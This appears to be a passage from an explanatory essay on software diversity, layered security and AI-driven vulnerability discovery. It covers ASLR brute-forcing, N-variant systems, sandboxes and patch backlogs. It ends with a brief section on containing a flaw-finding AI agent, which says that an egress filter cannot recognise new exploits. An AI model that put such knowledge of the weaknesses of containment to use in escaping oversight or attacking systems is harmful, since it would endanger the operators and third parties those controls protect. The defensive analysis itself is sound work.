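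A firewall can also inherit flaws from ordinary software. In October 2026, attackers began using two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, including those built with WordPress. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. Palo Alto Networks also used PHP in its firewalls. Zorz (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*, reported on 22 October that every version of the firewalls' operating system was affected and had no fix yet. Fortinet and Cisco, which also make network equipment, were still checking which of their products contained the flaws.

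More than 22 million systems reachable from the internet were potentially affected. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 30 October, attackers had taken full control of some Palo Alto firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site. One exploit doesn't always work on every product that shares a flaw, because the surrounding software can block the attack. Here, the firewalls meant to protect networks were easier to compromise than the WordPress sites. *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the attacked firewalls had management pages open to the internet, so owners who had kept those pages private were much safer.

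Defensive products can also fail together without an attacker, as Cloudflare's filter did in December 2025. The largest such accident began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of attack on each computer, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's review, the software supplied 20 values for a rule to examine, but one of the new rules tried to use a 21st. The software read memory outside the space reserved for the values, and Windows crashed.

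CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines. Each machine had received the same file directly from CrowdStrike rather than being infected by another machine, so differences in their other software gave them no protection.

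The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. But airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them, because CrowdStrike's main customers included large organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

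## What software diversity protects against, and why fixed diversity wears out

Running different software on different machines stops an exploit from working everywhere only if the machines differ in something the exploit depends on. Suppose two branches of the library run the same catalogue software, one on Windows and one on Linux. An exploit for a flaw in Windows works only at the Windows branch, but a request for page zero works at both because it exploits a mistake in the catalogue software.

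### Natural, designed and automated diversity

Natural diversity comes from using products that different makers developed for their own reasons, such as Windows and Linux. Designed diversity means asking separate teams to each write a program from the same specification. With automated diversity, a tool makes each copy of one program slightly different, for example by rearranging it in memory or compiling it into different instructions.

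Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued for automated diversity in 1997, borrowing the idea from biology. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues note in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013) that Forrest's group proposed several techniques but built only one. It varied the layout of the stack, the memory that holds a program's temporary data, to defend against buffer overruns.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Flaws the variants still share |
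|---|---|---|
| Natural | The maker and most of the code | Flaws in common components and standards |
| Designed | The code, but not the specification | Errors in the specification, and mistakes that many programmers make |
| Automated | Memory layout or compiled instructions | Every logic error and missing check in the original program |

The most familiar automated technique is address-space layout randomisation, which places parts of a program at random positions in memory. An attacker who overruns the loan machines' 64-byte buffer can try to redirect the program to useful code, but has to supply that code's address. One address works everywhere if every copy of the program has the same layout, but with a random layout the address is usually wrong and the program crashes.

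Randomisation leaves the buffer overrun in place, so an attacker can still crash the program and may be able to overwrite a nearby value, such as an administrator flag, without knowing any address. It also does not protect against the page-zero or loan-history flaws, which an attacker exploits through the program's own features without knowing where anything is in memory.

These differences are usually static diversity, meaning that they are fixed when the software is built, installed or started, and then stay put.

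### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Designed diversity began as a way to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several separately written versions of a program process each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

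In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

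Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

Independently written versions can fail on the same inputs more often than chance predicts, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1,000 out of a million inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 100 inputs on average. If those failures were spread randomly over all million inputs, two versions would share only 0.01 failures on average. Because the failures all fall among the hard inputs, two versions share an average of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10, a thousand times as many.

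More generally, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. For a random input, the probability that two separately written versions both fail is:

E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ)

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Testing can't easily rule out shared failures in very reliable software either. If two versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same input only once in 10<sup>12</sup> inputs. Few organisations could run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

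Separate versions can be useful even if they don't fail independently. Garcia and colleagues point out that coincident failures were relatively rare in the 1986 data, and that combining versions could still reduce the overall failure rate.

### Programs written by language models

Language models make separate versions much cheaper to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and then ran on the million random inputs.

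At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the expected overlap comes from one poor program that failed 10,469 times. Excluding that program widens the gap, with only about 30 shared failures expected and at least 419 remaining.

The other 20 flawed programs often made the same mistake. Part of the task was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. Faults in geometric calculations had also caused many of the shared failures in 1986. The 21 flawed programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 81 of those 121 pairs, the two programs were written in different languages.

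Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The majority was right every time in 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups. However, 10,296 of those groups were bound to succeed because they contained at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed. Only the other 1,548 succeeded because flawed programs failed on different inputs.

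In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then discarded programs that failed basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of the remaining programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, 71.8% did.

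Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The researchers chose problems that were moderately difficult for models, and several of the models were small or old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. But neither study provides evidence that asking for another version produces an independent one.

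Both studies counted wrong answers, which are not always vulnerabilities, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A group of three that fails on 131 inputs in a million is quite reliable in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it every time. The more useful result for security is that in 5,452 of the groups, or 32%, the majority was wrong on at least one input.

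These results may matter for natural diversity too. If three rival companies use the same few models to write their software, their products could share mistakes even if they have no code in common.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

Different operating systems seem to share few flaws, at least when they have little common code. Garcia and colleagues examined entries from 1994 to 2011 in NIST's public vulnerability database for 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD families. They found that several combinations of these systems shared few vulnerabilities.

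The comparison may exaggerate the risk because it treats every shared vulnerability as if one exploit could work on all the affected systems, when an attacker might have to write a different exploit for each. It may also miss some shared vulnerabilities, because the database lists only reported flaws and its records of which products they affect may be incomplete. Although the study is old, choosing systems from different families is probably still safer than choosing two Linux distributions, since both distributions would have been exposed to a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail.

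Garcia and colleagues studied systems that keep working after an attacker takes over some of their parts. A common design uses 3*f* + 1 copies of a service to tolerate *f* compromised ones, so four copies can tolerate one. If all four run the same operating system, the attacker can take over one with a zero-day and quickly repeat the attack on a second. If their operating systems share no flaws, the attacker needs *f* + 1 different zero-days, or two in this case, and somebody may patch the first flaw before the attacker finds the second.

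### Guessing a randomised layout

Automated diversity can produce far more variants than there are operating systems. PaX, an early layout randomiser for Linux, used 16 random bits to position a program's shared code on 32-bit computers. That gave 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) possible layouts, so an exploit written for one layout would almost never work on another.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) defeated this protection by guessing the memory layout. They attacked an Apache web server to which they had added a buffer overrun. Each wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, but Apache replaced it with a new process that had the same layout. The attacker could rule out layouts one by one and recognize the correct one by a noticeable delay. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

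The true average may be longer. One trial took 810 seconds, so searching all the layouts must take at least that long. If the attacker guesses at a steady rate, the average over many trials should be at least half that, or 405 seconds. On the security mailing list Dailydave, a reader called Brad also objected that the test conditions were unrealistically favourable, because Apache allowed 150 simultaneous connections and other server programs behave differently. Shacham and colleagues say 150 was Apache's default. The attack would have taken longer on a server that allowed fewer connections, but 65,536 guesses is still a small number for a computer.

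Changing the layout after every guess helps surprisingly little. With *n* random bits and a fixed layout, the correct guess is equally likely to come at any point in the search, so the average number of guesses is (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)/2, or about 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If the layout changes each time, every guess has a 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of success, and the average is 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For 16 bits:

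| Layout | Average number of guesses | Chance of surviving 65,536 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | About 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>) | 0% |
| Changes after every guess | 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) | 37% |

Re-randomising as often as possible therefore helps only as much as adding one random bit. Adding many bits helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available to randomise. At the speed of their attack, that would increase the average time to succeed from 216 seconds to more than a century.

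They doubted that monitoring for crashes would solve the problem on 32-bit machines. If the server reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the sender's address doesn't stop an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers and uses each of them once. Shutting the server down after a crash stops the guessing, but it lets anyone who can cause a crash take the website offline.

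An attacker who can't guess the layout can try to learn it through a second flaw that makes the program reveal part of its memory. PaX moved a whole block of shared code by a single random distance, so one leaked address revealed the position of everything in the block. More random bits don't help after a leak, but re-randomising does, because the leaked address is useless once the layout changes. Re-randomising won't stop an attacker who obtains and uses the address within seconds.

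AI systems can already find ways round layout randomisation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview gained administrator rights on Linux and other operating systems without human help, using exploits that included bypasses of the kernel's randomised layout.

### What fixed variants cost an attacker

Suppose 1,000 libraries are split evenly among unrelated catalogue programs, and finding a flaw in one program and writing an exploit for it costs an attacker $100,000 on average. The cost of attacking all the libraries rises roughly in proportion to the number of programs. With one program, it is about $100 per library. With ten, it is about $1,000 per library, which may be more than a criminal could earn from each.

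The attacker has to do this work only once. After they have an exploit for each program, attacking another library takes almost no effort until somebody patches the flaws or replaces the programs. If new libraries keep choosing from the same ten catalogues, the average effort per victim keeps falling.

The formula also assumes that work on one variant doesn't help with the next. If the variants share a flaw and differ only in their details, the attacker can find the flaw once and adapt the exploit at a cost of *p* for each further variant. The total is then:

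*c* + (*k* − 1)*p*

For unrelated programs, *p* is about the same as *c*, and this becomes *k* · *c*. For the randomised copies of Apache, *k* was 65,536, but *p* was only a few minutes of automated guessing. Even a large number of variants therefore gives little protection if an attacker can easily adapt an exploit to each one.

AI seems to be reducing *c*. OpenAI has built a system in which AI agents search the Linux kernel for flaws, try to reproduce each one, write exploits and draft patches. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one run in mid-October 2026 took 30 hours and cost $1,213,430. The run reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights, at just under $1,280 each. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits from an earlier model.

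The October run also produced exploits for 291 flaws that leak information. Some leaks of this kind can reveal a randomised layout, so a ready supply of them could reduce *p* as well as *c*.

All 948 exploits were for one commonly used Linux distribution, so they don't show what it costs to adapt an exploit to other variants. They also require an account on the machine, and exploits that work across the internet may cost more. But $1,280 is probably less than a specialist would charge for a few days' work, so *c* has fallen for this type of flaw. If an exploit for a library catalogue cost the same, exploits for all ten programs would cost $12,800, or about $13 per library.

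The same system can help defenders. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the company generated patches for all 948 vulnerabilities. If the kernel's maintainers adopt them and owners install them, attackers will have to look for flaws that are harder to find, which should raise *c* again.

Fixed variants also give attackers time to collect exploits. The correlated-loss model treated each year separately, but an attacker doesn't have to use an exploit in the year of its discovery. Suppose *c* has fallen so far that attackers have a 50% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any given one of ten variants. The chance that they have been able to attack all ten at once is:

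| Time | If every exploit stops working at the end of the year | If exploits keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 73% |
| 10 years | 1% | 99% |

Real exploits fall between these extremes, because somebody else may find and report a flaw while an attacker is saving it. But how well the variants protect against a simultaneous failure depends on how quickly old exploits stop working. An organisation that chooses ten products and then rarely updates them may have very little of that protection left after a few years.

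### Changing the target

Moving-target defence means changing a system regularly so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Re-randomising memory is one example. In 2004, Shacham and colleagues thought that re-randomising a C program while it was running wasn't feasible, and that it had to restart to get a new layout.

Defenders can also regularly restore a server from a clean copy, which removes an intruder even if nobody has noticed the break-in. But the clean copy has the same flaws, so the attacker can break in again. If the library restores its server every hour and the attacker needs 216 seconds to get back in, the attacker still controls the server 94% of the time.

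*Diverse OS Rejuvenation for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2011) proposes restarting each recovered server with different software, so that the attacker needs another exploit to get back in. However, only a limited number of operating systems can run a given service. If the library rotates among four, an attacker who has an exploit for each can break in after every change.

Automated diversity provides many more versions to rotate through. Roeder and Schneider proposed regularly restarting each server with a newly generated variant of its program, and built a firewall and a storage service that worked this way. After each restart, the attacker would have to spend the effort *p* again to adapt the exploit, unless the exploit relied on a logic error that all the variants shared.

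Frequent changes use computing power and can interrupt the service. *n-m-Variant Systems* (Polinsky, Martin and colleagues, 2019) combines regular restarts with several variants of a web application, and gives administrators a setting, *m*, to balance security against performance and resource use. Restarting more often helps most when it leaves attackers too little time to learn the new version. A daily restart might stop a person who needs a week to adapt an exploit, but not an AI agent that needs an hour.

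### Running variants side by side

When variants run on separate machines, an attacker can attack them one at a time. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed running them together as a single server, so that an attack has to work on all of them with the same input. One component copies each request to every variant, and a monitor compares their behavior. If it differs, the monitor stops the variants and restarts them in a clean state.

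Suppose a server has two variants, and every memory address that is valid in one is invalid in the other. Both give the same answers to ordinary requests. An exploit that contains a fixed address can't work on both, because the address is invalid in at least one. When that variant tries to use the address, the operating system reports an error, and a monitor stops the server before it sends a reply.

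Let *E*<sub>0</sub> and *E*<sub>1</sub> be the sets of inputs that compromise each variant. Cox and colleagues design the variants so that, for a particular class of attack, the two sets have no input in common:

*E*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>1</sub> = ∅

They also have to show that an input which compromises one variant makes the other misbehave in a way the monitor can detect. If both conditions hold, the defence works even against an attacker who knows exactly how the variants differ. It has no secret layout to guess or leak, so it doesn't wear out as the attacker learns more. It also works on zero-days in the class it covers.

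Cox and colleagues also designed variants that stop an attacker from running injected code. Each variant requires a different tag on its instructions, so the injected code can have the right tag for only one of them. Their later paper, *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extends the approach to some attacks that corrupt data. For example, one variant might represent administrator status as 1 and the other as 0. If an attacker overwrites both values with 1, only the first variant treats the attacker as an administrator, and the monitor can detect the difference.

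This protection takes much more computing power, because both variants do most of the server's work. A server that was already at full capacity may handle only about half as many requests. The variants must also receive the same time, random numbers and other outside information, or they may disagree on harmless requests. An attacker can still interrupt the service by triggering the monitor repeatedly, although Cox and colleagues consider that better than a stolen database.

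The variants still share some software. Cox and colleagues built their prototype into the Linux kernel, so a flaw in that kernel or in the monitor could defeat the defence. Automatically generated variants of the library's catalogue would also skip the same check when somebody requested page zero, so they would return the same staff-only records and the monitor would find no difference.

Running two catalogues from different companies side by side might catch that exploit, because the second would probably hide the records. Earlier researchers tried this with web servers, sending each request to both Microsoft's server and Apache. Their monitor compared only the status codes, which indicate whether a request succeeded, so it would have missed a difference in the pages. A monitor that compares whole pages has to ignore harmless differences, since two products rarely produce identical pages.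 The library would also have to pay for both catalogues and keep their records synchronized.

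## Defences that do not have to recognise the attack

Running variants of a program side by side is one defence that works without recognising the exploit. Others limit who can send the exploit or what it can do, or remove the flaw it uses.

### Blocking connections that nobody needs

A default-deny policy blocks every connection except those the owner has listed. Segmentation applies the same idea inside an organisation by dividing its network into parts and restricting the traffic between them.

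Suppose the library has 50 machines: a catalogue server, a database server and 48 staff computers and loan machines. If each machine can open a connection to every other, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible routes for an attack. The library needs only 49 of them: one from each of the 48 staff computers and loan machines to the catalogue server, and one from the catalogue server to the database server. Blocking the rest removes 98% of the routes, and an intruder on a loan machine can then attack only the catalogue server.

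Attacks can still travel over the remaining routes. The catalogue has to accept requests from strangers, so the page-zero exploit gets through, and an intruder who takes over the catalogue server can use its permitted connection to the database. The list also needs upkeep, because temporary exceptions stay open until someone removes them.

The evidence for these defences comes mostly from individual incidents. The Palo Alto firewalls that attackers took over through PHP2Shell had management pages open to the internet. That supports blocking internet access to such pages, but it doesn't show how often segmentation stops an intruder who is already inside the network.

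### Limiting what a compromised program can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. The library's public search page doesn't need borrowers' addresses. If it uses a database account that can't read them, a request for page zero returns no addresses, even though the flaw is still there and nobody knows about it. The loan-history page is harder to protect this way because it has to read each reader's history at some point, so its account needs access to all of them.

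A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the program, for example by hiding most files from it or refusing some of its requests to the operating system. Its strength depends on the software that enforces the limits. According to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, the Linux kernel flaw Copy Fail of April 2026 let attackers break out of ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel. Bugcrowd lists two designs as unaffected: Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one.

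Some owners of shared-kernel systems were safe too. Exploiting Copy Fail required a kernel encryption interface that few programs use, so a sandbox that blocked access to that interface stopped the exploit. An owner who had blocked unneeded interfaces years earlier would have been protected before anyone found the flaw.

Closing interfaces still leaves some flaws within reach of attackers. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that 21 of OpenAI's Linux exploits gained administrator rights in the hardened test system that Google uses for a hacking competition. The system is designed to offer attackers very little, yet this one project nearly matched the 26 such exploits that contestants had demonstrated there in 2026. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of exploits that OpenAI tried.

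The stronger barriers also have flaws. Anthropic's models found a high-severity vulnerability in Firecracker that let a virtual machine cause memory errors on the host (Anthropic, 2026).

### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a buffer unless the programmer adds a check. Memory-safe languages prevent this by default. If the library's loan-machine program were written in Rust, a 200-byte message would normally stop the program with an error instead of overwriting the memory next to the 64-byte buffer. An attacker could still crash the program but could not take it over this way.

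The best large-scale figures come from Google's Android phone system. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with the usual industry figure of about 70%. Android contains about five million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million.

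That comparison probably favours Rust, because the older code has had more years of scrutiny. But if the Rust code contained ten such flaws instead of one, the rate would be two per million lines, still 500 times lower. Google also had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, so the safer language doesn't seem to have made development less reliable.

Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections in sections marked "unsafe", which they need to control hardware or work with C code. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Firecracker is written in Rust, but it still had a memory error.

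Old code is a bigger limitation. In an undated guide, the Android Open Source Project says that over 70% of the platform's code is memory-unsafe and that rewriting all of it isn't feasible. Rust also doesn't prevent the page-zero or loan-history flaws, because a program can skip a permission check in any language. Memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days Google counted for 2025, so eliminating them would have left attackers with most of the others.

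### Proving that code matches its specification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core (a microkernel) that keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a computer-checked proof covering about 8,700 lines of its C code in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The proof rules out buffer overruns and any other departure from the specification in that code. Testing had found 16 defects, and the researchers found another 144 while working on the proof.

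The 2009 proof rests on several assumptions:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- The hardware behaves as its documentation describes.
- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct, as is the code that starts the kernel.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't interfere with the kernel.

Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. The proof still depends on the hardware working correctly, and it does not rule out attacks that infer secrets from how long operations take.

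Failures of verified software tend to come from the assumptions its proofs rely on. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected each system to the network and disk. None were in the protocols the developers had proved correct.

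A verified kernel would reliably confine an intruder who took over the library's catalogue, but it would not repair the catalogue. Verifying the catalogue could expose the page-zero flaw if someone had specified that public searches never return staff-only records. The labour required has limited the method so far, since the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI systems can now write many computer-checked proofs, so a similar project would probably take much less work today, though people still have to decide what the specification should require.

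### Installing patches sooner

A patch removes the flaw, so it stops every exploit for it, however well disguised. But nobody can write a patch until somebody has found the flaw, and owners are often slow to install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. The credit-rating company Moody's based these figures on data from February 2026, covering flaws disclosed in the previous two years.

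Estimates of the benefit of faster patching differ widely. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) compared the publication dates of 1,656 flaws with the dates on which CISA listed them as exploited. CISA listed 12.9% of them on or before the day of publication and 46.9% more than a year after it. If every patch had been available at publication, an owner who installed each one within 30 days would have patched about 70% of the flaws before CISA listed them. Installing each patch within a week would have raised that to 77%.

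Rapid7's data suggests a much smaller benefit. It shows that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), so an owner who takes a week to install patches would be in time for at most 29% of exploited flaws. Heaton's figures probably make patching look more timely than it was, because CISA can list a flaw long after the first attack. They still show that attackers keep finding uses for old flaws, which is a good reason to install even a very late patch.

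No owner can install every patch at once. Tsarfaty and Begam advise choosing which to install first by how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw, how exposed the system is, and how much damage a break-in could do. Default-deny rules and sandboxes reduce the exposure and the potential damage, which gives the owner more time to patch.

### How layers combine

Each of these defences fails to stop some attacks, so owners use several together. A second layer adds little if it fails on the same attacks as the first.

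Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as an encrypted file that neither can read. The shared cause then defeats both layers on *c* = 1% of attacks. Let *u* be the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons on the other attacks. Each layer still misses 5% overall, so:

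*c* + (1 − *c*)*u* = 0.05

This gives a *u* of about 4.04%. The chance that both layers fail is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*u*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.2%

That is nearly five times the figure for independent layers, and more layers of the same kind barely reduce it:

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
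| None | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Nine tenths | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A second filter with the same rules or parser as the first belongs near the bottom of the table, because it misses the same attacks or misreads the same requests. Buying the second filter from another company may give the library a different parser, but neither company can have written a rule for a flaw that nobody has reported. Even filters from different companies can therefore often miss the same zero-day exploits.

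A layer of defence adds more protection if it works differently from the others. The one potential memory flaw in Android's Rust code was a buffer overrun in an image-reading component, which Google caught before release. Android's memory allocator places inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, and Vander Stoep reports that these made the flaw impossible to exploit. This protection didn't depend on the Rust code being correct, just as Vercel's runtime defence against React2Shell didn't depend on the filter recognising the request.

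Extra layers can also add flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists high-severity vulnerabilities in the intrusion detection system Suricata and the virus scanner ClamAV. If the library adds a scanner that opens every uploaded file, an attacker can try to exploit the scanner. The scanner should run in a sandbox, with no access to the database.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks the flaws from its dashboard, listed 217 as fixed as of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had received another 4,866. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Only 15 of the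 fixes had appeared in the ledger since early September.

Anthropic's count is higher, at 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only entries whose status in the ledger is "fixed". Anthropic's total is probably the better measure of repair. Both counts exclude flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products and fix without recording them in Anthropic's ledger.

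An earlier version of the dashboard shows the trend. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures for May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports fixed doubled. Over these five months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and released about 100 fixes. The true gap in reporting may be slightly larger, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

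Some reports in the backlog do not describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. One project's results may not be typical, but maintainers have to assess a report before they can fix the flaw it describes.

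Human review is the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. OpenAI pays for more of this work through its Patch the Planet programme, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and write a patch before contacting the maintainer. The Hacker News reports that researchers also review each exploit and patch from OpenAI's Linux project before they go to the maintainers.

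Companies with large security teams seem to keep up better. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Owners still have to install the patches, and Anthropic says its 629 fixes may not be widely installed.

### Will defenders or attackers gain more?

One forecast is that AI will favour defenders in the long run. A maker can search its own code before release, fix what it finds and send the fix to everyone. Suppose a program has *F* flaws, programmers add *a* new ones each year, and defenders remove a share *r* of the total. Next year's number is:

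*F* + *a* − *rF*

The number of flaws, *F*, levels off when the number removed each year, *rF*, equals the number added, *a*, so *F* = *a*/*r*. If programmers add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove 10% of the total each year, *F* settles at 1,000. If AI raises the removal rate to 50%, *F* settles at 200. Scanning code before release also reduces *a*. With fewer flaws left, attackers have to search harder for each one, and the search may eventually cost more than it earns them.

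Defenders can also delete code instead of repairing it. TechSpot reports that Linux maintainers removed a group of old drivers and the software for ISDN, an old telephone technology, as AI-generated bug reports increased. This also removed any undiscovered flaws in that code from new kernels.

The opposing forecast is that old and unmaintained systems will keep attackers ahead. A medical scanner that nobody updates has an *r* of zero, so it keeps all its flaws while AI makes them easier to find and exploit. Moody's analysts expect small and medium-sized companies to become more worthwhile targets for this reason.

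Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that software makers have already fixed. Anthropic gave two of its models a set of Firefox flaws that were patched in the browser's next version. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced about two months later, did so 181 times. Only people who had not updated Firefox were vulnerable to these exploits.

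Both forecasts could be right, each about different systems. A hospital might have browsers that update themselves every few weeks and a scanner that its maker stopped supporting years ago. AI could make the browsers much safer while making the scanner easier to attack, and an attacker needs only one way in. For the scanner, segmentation may be the best defence available.

The two forecasts differ most on how far gains in well-maintained software will reduce successful attacks overall. Several measurements would help to separate them:

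| What to measure | Result that would favour defenders | Result that would favour attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found when the same model scans the same program again after repairs | The number falls sharply | It stays about the same |
| Time until half of installed systems have a patch | It falls faster than attackers' time to exploit | It stays near three months |
| Share of break-ins that begin on unsupported systems | It stays small | It grows as other systems improve |
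| Attackers' zero-days that defenders had already found | Defenders had fixed most of them | Most were waiting in a backlog |

So far there is little sign that flaws are running out. OpenAI reported 24 Linux exploits of the same type in June and 948 in November, but it used a stronger model and a different process the second time, so the comparison doesn't show how much effect repairs have had.

There is also little data on whether different people find the same flaws. Anthropic counts a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of its own, so the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger don't support VulnCheck's view that others are finding flaws while reports wait. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were publicly discussing a third of OpenAI's Linux flaws, which is better evidence of overlap. Fixing all 4,458 flaws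 in the backlog would take away many of attackers' zero-days if attackers often find the same flaws as defenders, but defenders would still face most of the same attacks if such overlap is rare.

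## Containing a capable AI that works over the internet

Suppose the library uses an AI agent to maintain its catalogue software, and the agent is good at finding flaws. To keep it from breaking into other computers, the library can filter what the agent sends out, and the owners of any computers it might reach can separately protect them.

Protecting the other machines is ordinary computer security, and it depends on millions of owners, many of whom take months to install a patch. The library can filter the agent's outgoing traffic without their help, and can decide in advance what the agent may connect to. But an egress filter is no better than any other filter at recognising a new exploit.

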